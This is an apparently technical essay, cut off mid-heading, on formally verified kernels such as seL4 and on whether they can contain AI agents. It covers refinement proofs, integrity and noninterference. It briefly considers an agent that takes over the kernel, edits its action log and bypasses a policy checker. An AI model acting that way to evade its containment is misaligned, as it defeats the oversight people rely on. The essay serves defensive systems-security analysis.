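# Formally verified kernels as a basis for trusting systems that run AI agents

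## Trusted kernels, formal proof and the argument for building on them

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls a computer's memory, processor time and devices. All other programs on the machine reach those resources through the kernel, including AI agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or network services. Since 2009, a few kernels have been formally verified, which means that a machine-checked proof shows that a model of the program satisfies a precise statement of what it must do, in every case the model covers. The best known is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code and was developed by a group in Sydney. A more recent one is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon Web Services built for its cloud servers.

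Formally verified kernels appeal to anyone who has to run an agent without being sure how it will behave. The argument is that if the kernel provably keeps programs apart, the agent stays in its compartment whatever it tries. That conclusion depends on several premises, and a proof about the kernel establishes only some of them.

### Kernels, microkernels and hypervisors

Processors run code in at least two modes. Code in kernel mode has direct access to all the hardware, while code in user mode can touch only what the operating system permits. Linux has a monolithic kernel, which means that file storage, networking and device drivers all run in kernel mode together. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines and estimates that it contains tens of thousands of bugs. (Gernot Heiser's group developed seL4, so he is an expert witness with a stake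 in the answer.)

A single bug that lets an attacker run code in kernel mode can defeat all the protections that rely on the kernel. Protections such as user accounts, file permissions and browser sandboxes depend on memory contents that the kernel maintains and code that it schedules, and kernel-mode code can change either. The same applies to protections added for AI agents, such as a log of the agent's actions or a policy checker, which allows or refuses each action an agent requests according to written rules. An agent that controlled the kernel could edit the log and bypass the checker.

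A microkernel is a kernel kept minimal by moving drivers, file systems and networking into ordinary user-mode programs. The kernel itself mostly provides isolation and a controlled way for one program to call a function in another. The caller needs explicit authorisation and can enter only at points the other program exports. An attacker who takes over the file server therefore does not automatically control the rest of the system. Heiser cites his own group's study of Linux flaws rated critical, which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to below critical severity, leaving about one in six still critical.

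A small kernel still has bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would leave ten to thirty in a 10,000-line kernel. He also points to critical vulnerabilities in the commercial microkernel-based systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. He says the more important benefit of a small kernel is that people can prove it correct.

A hypervisor is privileged software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and separates them, much as a kernel separates programs. Each virtual machine can run its own copy of Linux. seL4 can serve as a microkernel and a hypervisor at once. A container is a group of programs that shares the host's kernel. It provides weaker separation than a virtual machine because a flaw in that kernel can expose the host and its other containers. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security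 boundaries* reports that an AI system from the security firm XBOW found such a flaw in 2026, in a part of Linux that human reviewers had largely overlooked. Exploiting it requires network-administration rights, which many privileged containers have. Virtual machines are not immune either, as Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* describes a flaw dating from 2008, since patched, that let code in a virtual machine reach the host.

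Developers usually respond to such flaws by finding and patching them. Heiser (2022) argued in *ML accelerates the cyber arms race* that machine learning makes this a losing strategy, because it speeds up the search for flaws on both sides while people still have to write, test and deploy each fix. The claim that people have to write the fixes looks weaker now than in 2022, but deployment still seems slow. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* that six Linux flaws became public in October, one of them with a working exploit for full administrative control and no merged fix.

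### "Trusted" and "trustworthy"

The trusted base of a system, called the trusted computing base (TCB) in the literature, is all the hardware and software whose failure could break a stated security property. The base changes with the property, so its size can't be given until the property is named. For example, if a network driver handles only encrypted messages, an attacker who takes over the driver still can't read them, so the driver is outside the trusted base for confidentiality (no unauthorised learning of data). But the attacker can throw every message away, so the driver is inside the base for availability (no unauthorised denial of resources). Whether it is inside the base for integrity (no unauthorised change to data) depends on whether the encryption scheme also detects tampering.

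Ross Anderson's *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook, uses the US National Security Agency's definitions of "trusted" and "trustworthy". A trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, an agency employee who sells key material to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy. The Linux kernel on a shared server is likewise trusted, whether or not its users think it is reliable, because their data depends on it.

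Formal verification attempts to make a trusted component trustworthy. Heiser writes in his 2026 article that the proof takes the kernel "out of the TCB" (trusted computing base), leaving only mathematics, the proof's assumptions and the hardware to be trusted. By Anderson's definition, however, a proved kernel stays in the trusted base, because if an assumption were false and the kernel failed, the property that depends on the kernel would fail too.

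### The reference monitor and the separation kernel

The idea of concentrating security in a small, analysable core dates from James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted a single computer to serve users with different security clearances at the same time. The study took the main threat to be a malicious user who was authorised to write and run programs on the machine. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, and none that the study's panel knew of had ever failed to break in. The panel added that even if a team found no flaw, the system's security would remain unknown.

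The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The study found that a Honeywell operating system of the time did not meet these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended that check whenever the operating system's supervisor ran on the user's behalf, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. The supervisor could not serve as the mechanism either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse. The study called the software part of a proper reference monitor a "security kernel".

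Nine years later, in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) argued that the security kernels built in the meantime had a problem because they imposed one policy on the entire system. For example, a program that queues documents for a printer has to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the kernel's rules then forbid it to delete a less classified file after printing it. Designers got round this by exempting the program from the rules as a "trusted process". Real systems needed many such exemptions, so the trusted base became the kernel plus all the exempt programs, and nobody had a theory of what to prove about the combination.

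Rushby's answer was a kernel with no policy at all. A separation kernel gives each component an environment that the component cannot tell apart from a physical machine of its own, with communication lines to certain other components and no others. Suppose the kernel carries out an operation for a component called red, and the operation moves the real machine from state X to state Y. Two of Rushby's six conditions are then:

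- red's view of Y is the state that red's private machine would have reached from red's view of X;
- the view of any other component, say black, is the same in Y as in X.

The remaining four cover devices and the choice of the next operation.

Small components on top of the kernel enforce the security policy. Rushby describes an encryption unit that sits between a computer and a network. Its red component receives readable data from the computer, and its black component sends encrypted data to the network. Packet headers must pass from red to black unencrypted, so they bypass the encryption. The red software could leak data through this bypass, and it is too large and complex to verify. Rushby therefore puts a "censor" on the bypass, a simple program that checks whether the traffic looks like legitimate headers. The censor is the only software besides the kernel with a security-critical task.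 It does not close the leak entirely, but Rushby says it reduces the capacity for illicit messages to an acceptable level. In a similar design for an AI agent, the agent would take the place of the red component, because it is too complex to verify, and a policy checker would take the place of the censor.

### What a proof establishes

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, and writing a complete one is harder than it sounds. Heiser (2025), in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, shows this with a function that sorts a list of integers. Call the input A and the output R. One might require that:

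1. R is a list of integers.
2. R has the same length n as A.
3. R is in order, so that each element is at least as large as the one before it.
4. Every element of R occurs in A.
5. Every integer occurs exactly as often in R as in A.

Conditions 1 to 3 do not fully specify sorting, because a function that ignores the values in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1 satisfies all of them. Given [7, 3, 9], it returns [0, 1, 2], which has the right length and is in order. Condition 4 excludes that function but still allows one that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. Only adding condition 5 excludes every function that does not sort. Heiser leaves this condition in words and jokes that he would get the formula wrong. One way to write it formally is that, for every integer v, the number of positions at which R contains v equals the number at which A contains v. This implies conditions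 2 and 4, which makes them redundant.

Someone could prove without error that the useless function meets conditions 1 to 3, and truthfully call it verified. A proof shows only that code meets its specification, so one learns little from hearing that a kernel is verified without knowing the specification. Even all five conditions for sorting don't limit how long the function may take or prevent it from leaking the list through its running time. In his 2026 article, Heiser grants that no proof can completely close the gap between a specification and what people expect of it, because those expectations are themselves informal. Proving particular properties of the specification, such as confidentiality, can narrow the gap.

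Testing runs a program on chosen inputs. There are more than 10^96 different lists of ten 32-bit integers, so tests can only sample them, whereas a proof covers them all. People produce such proofs in two main ways, and in both someone has to decide what to prove. With a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq or Lean, a person (or a program) writes the argument and the software checks each step, which is slow but places few limits on what one can prove. An SMT solver decides many logical and arithmetic formulas automatically, so the person mostly supplies the specification and some hints. In 2025 Heiser thought that the automatic tools take relatively little effort where they work but handle only fairly simple specifications, and he did not expect them to manage anything as complex as seL4 soon.

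### The argument in five premises

The case for resting trust in a machine that runs AI agents on a verified kernel is then roughly this:

1. A kernel small enough to prove can enforce isolation. This takes more than code that matches its specification, since a faithful implementation of a specification that let programs read each other's memory would isolate nothing.

2. The effort stays affordable as the proved part grows and changes. Kernels gain features and move to new processors, and a change to the code can invalidate the proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, describe a programme of scaling proofs from seL4 up to larger systems, which makes sense only if the cost stays within reach.

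3. What the proof assumes about the machine and tools holds in practice. Heiser (2019), in *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy*, lists among the assumptions that the hardware is free of bugs and malicious circuitry and that the proof checker is correct. The 1972 study also assumed working hardware, and thought that faults there had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents.

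4. Everything else that isolation depends on is either open to proof as well, or can go where its failure does no harm. Heiser's 2019 slides show the trusted base as much larger than the microkernel, because an application may also rely on drivers, a file server, a network stack and so on. Rushby's red component illustrates the alternative to proof: leave the program unverified and control its channels.

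5. The rules that people can state formally exclude the harms feared from an AI agent. "The agent may not write outside this directory" translates readily into mathematics. "The agent may not mislead the person reading its report" does not, at least not in any obvious way. The premise is that rules of the kind people can formalise, well chosen and combined, cover enough of what they worry about.

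The full conclusion needs all five premises, but weaker conclusions need only some of them. Without the premise about machines and tools, the theorem still holds for the model but may not hold for the actual computer. Someone who accepts the first four premises but rejects the fifth still has a good reason to want a verified kernel, because it would keep an agent away from other people's data. They would have no assurance about what the agent does with the access its owner gave it.

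## Proving that a kernel does what its specification says: seL4

The first premise, that a small kernel can enforce isolation, depends partly on the kernel's code following its specification. This property is called functional correctness, and seL4's developers in Sydney proved it in 2009 for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the original proof. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's later extensions, including one from the C code to the machine code that the processor runs.

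### Objects and capabilities

Programs use seL4 by acting on kernel objects. For example, a thread object holds the state of a running program, and a page table translates a program's addresses into physical memory locations. To act on an object, a program needs a capability, which is an unforgeable token that identifies the object and its holder's rights over it. Five of the six system calls (requests to the kernel) require a capability, and the sixth only lets a program give up the processor.

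Free memory is also an object in seL4, called untyped memory. A program that needs a page table calls the kernel to "retype" some untyped memory for which the program holds a capability. The kernel sets up the page table in that memory and returns a capability for the table.

### Three descriptions of the kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of seL4, all expressed in the language of the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

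The abstract specification describes what each system call does but not how. It defines the exact format of requests and error reports, and otherwise uses sets, lists and trees. Where several outcomes would be acceptable, it allows all of them. For example, its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing.

The executable specification adds detail about how the kernel works. The team wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language, and used a tool to translate it into Isabelle/HOL. They also connected the prototype to a hardware simulator and ran real user programs on it, so the designers could try out the kernel before the C version existed. The scheduler in this specification keeps a queue of threads for each priority level, searches the queues from the highest priority down, and runs the first ready thread it finds.

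The team wrote the C code by hand instead of shipping the Haskell version. Haskell's runtime system is much bigger than seL4 and would also have needed verifying, and its garbage collection does not suit real-time use. The programmers kept to a subset of C that leaves out features such as "goto" and calls through function pointers. In the formal model of this C code, memory is a function from addresses to bytes, and data types are defined on top of it.

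### Refinement

A detailed program refines a more abstract one if every behaviour of the detailed program is also a behaviour of the abstract one. The two main theorems of the 2009 paper are that the executable specification refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the executable specification. Therefore, the C code refines the abstract specification.

To prove refinement, the team used a method called forward simulation. It starts from a relation R between states, where R(σ, s) means that the detailed state s represents the abstract state σ. For instance, a linked list in s might have to hold the same capabilities as a tree in σ. Whatever user programs can see has to be the same in both. The condition to prove is then, for all s, s′ and σ:

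**If R(σ, s) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ such that σ → σ′ and R(σ′, s′).**

If the two descriptions are in related states and the detailed one takes a step, the abstract one can take a step that leaves them related again. The starting states are related, so repeating this argument at each step shows that every run of the detailed program has a matching run of the abstract one. In the scheduler, for example, the queue search checks that a thread is ready before choosing it, and the abstract specification allows any ready thread to be chosen, so a matching abstract step always exists.

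The steps include those of both user programs and the kernel. The model lets a user program change any memory it can access, in any way. The theorem therefore covers buggy and malicious programs, and it covers an AI agent without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

The simulation condition only restricts steps that the code takes, so a kernel that froze on every request would satisfy it. The team therefore also proved that every system call terminates and that the kernel never fails. Failure here includes crashes, accesses to invalid addresses and violations of the C standard.

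Refinement is useful because it carries properties of the specification down to the code. Suppose a property P holds after every operation in the abstract specification. Every state s′ that the code reaches represents some state σ′ that the specification could have reached. Since P holds of σ′, it also holds of s′ when translated through R. A proof of such a property of seL4 can therefore use the abstract specification alone, which is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation.

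This doesn't work for every property. If a specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, an implementation that returns one bit of somebody's secret key still refines it, even though it leaks that bit. Confidentiality therefore needed a further proof. Refinement of the abstract specification alone also doesn't show that a ready thread will ever run, because the scheduler in the 2009 abstract specification could choose the idle thread every time. Showing that a ready thread will run requires the executable specification.

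### Turning free memory into a page table

The safety argument is hardest for two operations, retyping and deleting objects. A page table determines what physical memory a program can reach. If a program could still write to a block that once held its data after the kernel had turned that block into a page table, it could write its own entries and give itself access to the entire machine. So before the kernel reuses a block, it has to make sure that no reference to the old contents remains.

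Searching all of memory for leftover references would be slow. Instead, seL4 records which capability derives from which, and a single check on that record is enough. The check and the retyping look like this at the three levels:

- In the abstract specification, the record is a tree whose nodes are capabilities. The operation requires that the untyped capability has no children, and that the new page table lies entirely inside the untyped block without overlapping another object. It then creates the page table and adds a capability for it as a child of the untyped capability.
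- In the executable specification, the tree becomes a doubly linked list with some information about levels. Asking whether a capability has children becomes a comparison with its neighbour in the list, and adding a child becomes a few pointer updates.
- In the C code, the list entries and capabilities are packed bits. The original version fits a capability into 64 bits. A small tool generates the code that packs and unpacks the fields, together with proofs that this code is correct.

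The refinement proof must show that the comparison in the list gives the same result as checking the tree, and that the list still represents the tree after the C code changes it.

This leaves the question of why a single check is enough. The answer rests on invariants, which are conditions that hold before and after every operation. In simplified form, the 2009 paper gives these:

1. If an object is live, meaning that it contains references to other objects, then a capability for it exists somewhere.
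2. If an untyped capability covers part of the memory of another capability, then it descends from that other capability.
3. If a capability names an object inside the memory of an untyped capability, then it descends from that untyped capability.
4. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or indirectly.

Suppose an untyped capability has no children. By invariant 3, no capability names an object in its block, so by invariant 1 no object in the block is live. By invariant 4, nothing elsewhere refers to these objects, because any object that is referred to must contain a reference back, so the kernel can safely reuse the block. The team also had to prove that retyping preserves all these invariants, since the next operation relies on them.

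The team proved over 150 invariants. Some are simple. For example, objects do not overlap, and every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. According to Klein and colleagues, proving the invariants was typically harder than proving that two descriptions of a function correspond.

### How the design made the proof possible

Every kernel operation must preserve every invariant about shared data, so the designers had a strong reason to minimize shared data and complicated interactions. The kernel's top-level global state consists of five arrays, two integers and four pointers. Everything else is reachable through capabilities or page tables.

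Most kernels keep a heap, a pool of memory from which they take what they need, but seL4 has none. Heiser explains in his 2026 article that, apart from its fixed data and a bounded stack, the kernel hands all memory to the first user program when the machine starts. That program decides how to divide the memory, and any program that wants a new kernel object must supply the memory for it. The kernel therefore can't run out of memory, and a program can't use up another's memory by making requests. The proof is also easier, because it only has to show that the allocation mechanism works, regardless of how much memory each program should get. The drawback is that the program dividing the memory is part of the trusted base of the system above it and needs its own verification.

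The kernel handles most system calls in two phases. It first checks the arguments and the caller's authority without changing anything, and then carries out the request, which at that point can't fail. So the kernel never has to undo a half-finished operation, and the team didn't have to prove that undoing works.

Interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor, are a bigger problem. If one could arrive at any moment, the proof would have to consider the interrupt handler running between any two steps of the kernel. seL4 runs with interrupts switched off and checks for waiting ones only at a few chosen points in long operations, such as deleting an object. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt, and then restarts the system call with all its checks. The kernel stores the progress of the deletion in the object itself or in the last capability for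 it, which the team calls a "zombie", so the restarted call can continue from there. More of these points would make the kernel respond faster but would make the proof harder. All drivers except the one for the timer run as user programs, which keeps most of the complexity of devices out of the kernel. The proof covers a single processor core, and a multicore version needs further work.

In the 1970s, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that the simplifications it needed for verification made its kernel about ten times slower. In the seL4 team's 2009 measurements, by contrast, seL4 took 224 processor cycles to send a message one way, against 206 for OKL4, a related kernel with hand-written assembly code for this purpose. seL4 achieved this with a special fast path for the common case in which the receiver is already waiting and the message is short. The team had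 not yet verified the fast path in 2009, but by 2014 it had proved that the path has the same effect as the ordinary route.

### The defects that the proof uncovered

Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification exposed another 144. By Heiser's rule of thumb, 8,700 lines should contain at most about 26 defects, so the total of 160 is about six times the expected maximum. But the code was new, and the rule probably describes released software.

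None of the 144 bugs was a deep error. Most were typos, misreadings of the executable specification, or code that a programmer had forgotten to update after a change. In one case, the interrupt hardware signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF (255), but the code checked for zero. Many of the bugs could still have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The team had found the more serious mistakes earlier, in the proof between the two specifications. That stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the other half only made the proof easier. The bugs included missing checks on user input, assumptions that were too strong, and side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation. The team also found a surprising number of typos, although it had tested the executable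 specification fairly well.

Slides from NICTA (2009), the research institute where most of the team worked, give slightly different figures: 160 bugs in the C code and about 150 in each of the two specifications, 460 in total. The figure for C seems to include the 16 that were already known. By either count, well over half of the bugs were in the design and the specifications, which a tool that examines only C code would not have checked.

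The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite regular tests and more than a decade of deployment. Over the same period, people did find defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore one, and in the unverified parts of verified versions, such as the start-up code. This is the project's own count, and code that deals with hardware or several cores may simply be harder to get right. Still, the comparison is fairly good evidence that the proof made a practical difference, because similar people wrote both kinds of code for the same kernel.

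### Classes of bug that the proof excludes

Functional correctness rules out some familiar kinds of bug altogether, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Trustworthy Systems, in *The Proof*, and the 2009 paper between them name the following:

- buffer overflows, where code writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data;
- null pointers, misaligned pointers and pointers to the wrong type of data;
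- memory leaks, and the opposite mistake of releasing memory that is still in use;
- arithmetic overflows, and exceptions such as division by zero;
- anything whose effect the C standard leaves undefined;
- infinite loops and failed internal checks (assertions);
- errors in the checking of system call arguments, including arguments that an attacker has crafted.

Heiser adds stack overflows and attacks that hijack the order in which the kernel's code runs.

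The proof covers only the kernel, so a file server running on seL4 can still have a buffer overflow. The proof also doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification. The team acknowledged this but pointed out that the specification is smaller than the C code, uses simpler concepts, and can't contain many of the bugs that C code can.

### From C to machine code

A compiler translates the kernel's C code into the binary, the machine code that the processor runs. In 2009 the team had to assume that their compiler, GCC, did this correctly, though GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines, many times more than the kernel. In *Half talk*, Sewell and Myreen (2013) point to two further dangers: the team's formal model of C could be wrong, and the C standard itself is weak in places.

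An obvious remedy is to use a compiler that has already been verified. The team tried CompCert, and the verified kernel promptly crashed because the instructions for linking the compiled pieces relied on GCC behavior that the C standard doesn't guarantee. That was easy to fix, but kernel code also has to break the standard in places, for example by treating a number as a memory address. As the team understood it, the theorem about CompCert applies only to code that follows the standard in those places, so it could not be combined with the theorem about seL4.

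The alternative was translation validation, which means checking the compiler's output and leaving the compiler itself unverified. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, took ordinary GCC and checked the binary it produced. The method works like this:

1. A formal model from Cambridge defines what each Arm instruction does. Its developers tested it extensively against real processors.
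2. A tool takes the machine code of each compiled function and derives a mathematical function with the same effect. It proves the two equivalent in HOL4, a proof assistant whose logic is very close to that of Isabelle/HOL.
3. For each function, automatic tools, including SMT solvers, try to prove that the machine code refines the C code as the original proof models it.

If all the checks succeed, the binary refines the C code, which in turn refines the specification. It no longer matters whether the compiler, the linker or the model of C matches any particular interpretation of the C standard, because the proof runs from the specification to the machine code, with the C model only as an intermediate step. Klein and colleagues point out that the model could even include a compiler bug, and the result would stand as long as the kernel still met its specification.

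The compiler leaves the trusted base, although the verified kernel stays in it. If the compiler makes a mistake that matters, the proof fails and the developers know not to use the binary. Users of the proof must instead trust the instruction model and the automatic tools. The solvers work outside Isabelle/HOL, so the complete chain is not strictly one theorem in a single proof assistant.

In 2013, the method of Sewell and colleagues covered all the C functions in the original proof, about 9,500 lines by then, but not the assembly code or certain direct accesses to hardware. It could handle everything that GCC produced with moderate optimisation, and most of the kernel at the next optimisation level. The check has to be repeated for each new binary.

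### What is proved as of late 2026

A proof applies to a particular configuration of seL4, meaning a processor architecture, a set of features and often a specific board. The table below combines seL4's *Verified Configurations* (May 2026) with later news from Proofcraft (2026), a company led by members of the original proof team. The "mixed-criticality" version can strictly limit each task's processor time, so that critical and less critical tasks can share a processor. The security column covers the further proofs of integrity and confidentiality.

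| Configuration | C code matches specification | Security | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes, with fast path | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm as hypervisor | Yes, with fast path | No | No |
| 32-bit Arm, mixed-criticality | Only between the two specifications | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm as hypervisor | Yes, with fast path | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes; fast path in progress | Yes | Sources differ |
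| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes, without fast path | No | No |

The first row describes the best-covered board. A newer 32-bit Arm board has only the functional correctness proof. For 64-bit RISC-V, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists the proof about the binary as complete, but the project's list of configurations doesn't mention that proof.

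In March 2026 Heiser called the mixed-criticality version of seL4 unverified and expected its verification to be finished in 2027. Proofcraft announced functional correctness on RISC-V on 29 June and plans to port the proof to 64-bit Arm next. This version still lacks security proofs, so Heiser's forecast may prove about right for the full set of proofs.

"Verified seL4" can therefore mean different things. seL4's *Supported platforms* uses "FC" for platforms with only a functional correctness proof and reserves "Verified" for those that also have the security proofs.

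The x86 row matters a lot for AI agents because many of the servers that run them have Intel or AMD processors. The x86 proof that the seL4 developers announced in 2018 did not cover the fast path, the hardware support for virtual machines, the compiled binary or the security properties. The current list shows no progress on any of these. Someone who wanted to run an agent in a Linux virtual machine on such a server would need to use seL4 as a hypervisor, a configuration that no proof covers. On 64-bit Arm they would get functional correctness and the security proofs, but would still have to trust the compiler.

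## Proving that a kernel keeps programs apart

Functional correctness shows that the code follows its specification, but the specification itself can have security holes, as seL4's did. After the 2009 proof, the team checked the specification against two rules: a program may read or affect an object only if it holds a capability with the right to do so, and a program may not inappropriately gain new authority. *Provable Security* (Klein, Murray and colleagues, 2011) reports two violations. A program could turn a read-only capability for a thread into a read-write one, and another nominally read-only capability authorised a change of state. The C code implemented both behaviours as specified, so the functional correctness proof could not reveal them.

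The designers had planned systems in which these read-only rights made sense. They later found better ways to build such systems and paid less attention to the rights. Systems built the new way were safe, but a developer who had not read the specification carefully might have relied on a restriction the kernel did not enforce. The team removed the rights instead of adding checks, and updating the functional correctness proof took less than a person-week.

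Security therefore needs its own theorems. seL4 aims for integrity, availability and confidentiality between applications, and all three depend on what counts as authorised.

### From capabilities to a policy

Capabilities determine what a program may do in seL4, but a running system can contain hundreds of thousands of them, and their distribution changes constantly. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) therefore defines authorisation through a simpler policy. The system's designer gives every object a label, typically one per component, and draws a graph whose arrows show which kinds of access each label may have to the others. The kinds include Read, Write, Send, Receive and Grant (the right to pass capabilities along with a message). A catch-all kind, Everything, means complete control over the target.

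The policy is an upper bound on the authority in the system. A mathematical function extracts all the authority in a kernel state and translates it into arrows between labels. The state complies with the policy if the policy contains all these arrows. The function has to cover more than capabilities. For example, entries in a page table give a program access to memory, and a thread waiting to finish sending a message has authority to send it, because the kernel doesn't check the capability again when the message goes through.

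The theorems don't apply to every policy. If one program can grant capabilities to another, it might hand over rights that the policy denies to the recipient. Sewell and colleagues therefore treat a Grant connection as complete control in both directions. They also require that an untrusted program not have complete control over anything outside its own label. So two untrusted programs with a Grant connection must share a label, and the theorems then don't prove any separation between them.

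Some components need more power than this. One of the team's case studies was a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks with different classification levels, without letting information flow between them. The device's router is a complete copy of Linux. Whenever the user switches networks, a small manager program deletes the router and starts a new one with access only to the other network. The policy limits what the router can do, so nobody has to analyse Linux. But the manager has access to both networks, so someone has to verify separately that it doesn't misuse this access. Klein, Murray and colleagues say that such devices need fewer than 1,500 lines of trusted code apart from the kernel.

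### Integrity and availability

Suppose a program p is running, the kernel state s complies with the policy, and a kernel call takes s to s′. By the integrity theorem, the call makes only changes that the policy allows p to make. The program may change anything with its own label. If it has Send access to an endpoint (a kernel object for passing messages), it may also change the registers and message buffer of a thread waiting there, but only by completing a message transfer. The definition allows a few more changes of this kind, and everything else must stay the same.

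A second theorem, called authority confinement, shows that s′ also complies with the policy. Without this property, a program might use one call to acquire new authority and the next to exploit it. Together, the two theorems cover any number of calls, as long as the policy meets the conditions for each program that makes them. Calls by a trusted component, like the manager in the network device, need separate reasoning.

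Textbook definitions are simpler because they usually assume that a capability names one object and authorises changes only to that object. In seL4, a capability to send a message authorises changes to the endpoint, the sender's state, the receiver's state and the receiver's message buffer. A proof about the kernel's actual code has to deal with the interface that the code implements, even though one could design a neater interface on paper.

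The integrity proof took about ten person-months. Klein, Murray and colleagues estimate that it would have taken at least 25 person-years without the proof of functional correctness. It took less time because refinement let the team work with the abstract specification alone. They found no further violations during this proof, and the seL4 project reports that nobody has found an integrity defect in the verified code since.

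seL4 lists availability alongside integrity, but *seL4 Enforces Integrity* contains no separate theorem about it. Part of it follows from integrity. A program that can't change another's page tables or capabilities can't use them to take away its memory. Processor time is different, since a program with high priority could use all of it without changing anyone else's data. Preventing this requires a scheduler that reserves time for each program or group of programs.

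### Confidentiality as noninterference

A system leaks if two runs, with different secrets in one program and everything else the same, can look different to an observer who isn't authorised to learn the secrets. Noninterference is the property that such runs always look the same to the observer, who therefore learns nothing about the secrets.

*Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2012) formalised noninterference for systems like seL4. Programs belong to domains, and a policy lists the permitted flows of information between domains. The notation u ⇝ d means that information may flow directly from domain u to domain d. Let view(d, s) be everything d can observe in state s, including the memory it can read and any kernel data the kernel may legitimately reveal to it.

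Information can also flow indirectly. Suppose A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C, but not A ⇝ C. If A acts and then B acts, A's data may reach C through B. If B acts first and then A, it can't. For a sequence of actions α starting in state s, let sources(α, s, d) be the set of domains whose information may reach d in this way, including d itself. The theorem to prove is:

**If the scheduler is in the same state in s and t, and view(v, s) = view(v, t) for every v in sources(α, s, d), then view(d, s′) = view(d, t′) for all states s′ and t′ that α can lead to from s and t respectively.**

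Under the theorem, only domains with a permitted path to d can affect what d observes. These observations don't include how long operations take, so the theorem doesn't cover timing channels.

The scheduler has its own domain. Code in every domain can detect when it is running, so the policy must allow information to flow from the scheduler to all of them. If information could also flow into the scheduler, any domain could use the scheduler to send messages to any other. The policy therefore forbids all flows from other domains into the scheduler.

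A direct proof would have to deal with action sequences of every length. Murray and colleagues instead use two conditions about a single action a, performed by a domain u:

1. Suppose a can lead from s to s′ and from t to t′, the scheduler is in the same state in s and t, and view(d, s) = view(d, t). If u ⇝ d, suppose also that view(u, s) = view(u, t). Then view(d, s′) = view(d, t′).
2. If information may not flow from u to d, and a can lead from s to s′, then view(d, s) = view(d, s′).

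Condition 1 is enough to prove the theorem above. At the start, the two runs look the same to every domain in sources(α, s, d). Any domain v that can still pass information to d after the first action was already in that set, and so was the domain u that performed the action, if u ⇝ v. Condition 1 then implies that the runs still look the same to v. The same argument applies to each later action. After the last one, only d is left in the set, so the runs still look the same to d.

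Condition 1 alone would still let d detect that u had acted. Condition 2 prevents this, much as Rushby required that an operation for his red component leave black's view unchanged. Together, the two conditions are equivalent to a stronger property called noninfluence. Murray and colleagues suggest that noninfluence may be too strong for systems with a fixed, public schedule, because the schedule already reveals to each domain what ran before it. The weaker property, nonleakage, may suit such systems better.

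### When a specification leaves choices open

Refinement can break confidentiality. In the earlier example, the specification allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, and the implementation returns a bit of a secret key. Some definitions of noninterference would count the specification as secure because it allows both results whatever the key is. Klein, Murray and colleagues note that many common definitions have this weakness.

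Condition 1 avoids the problem because it applies to every pair of possible outcomes. If s and t are the same state, the condition requires that all the states an action can lead to from there look the same to d. The specification above fails this condition because the caller can see whether it got 0 or 1. A specification that passes can't have an insecure refinement of this kind, because refinement only removes possible behaviours, and a condition that holds for every possible step still holds when there are fewer steps.

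The drawback is that the specification can't leave open any choice whose result a domain can detect. seL4's abstract specification left such choices open in several places. For example, its scheduler could pick any ready thread, and a domain can detect whether it is running. By 2012 the team had proved confidentiality for 98% of the functions in the abstract specification, in less than 15 person-months. The remaining functions left open choices that the implementation might use confidential information to make.

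The team solved this by writing a more detailed specification that settles these choices. It refines the original abstract specification, and the C code refines it in turn, so a confidentiality proof for the detailed specification also applies to the code. Reasoning about the C code directly would also avoid the problem, but the team's experience suggested that this takes about ten times as much effort.

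Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) completed the proof in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*. The proof covers 8,830 lines of C code and was, to their knowledge, the first complete machine-checked proof of information-flow security for the implementation of a general-purpose microkernel.

### A one-way channel

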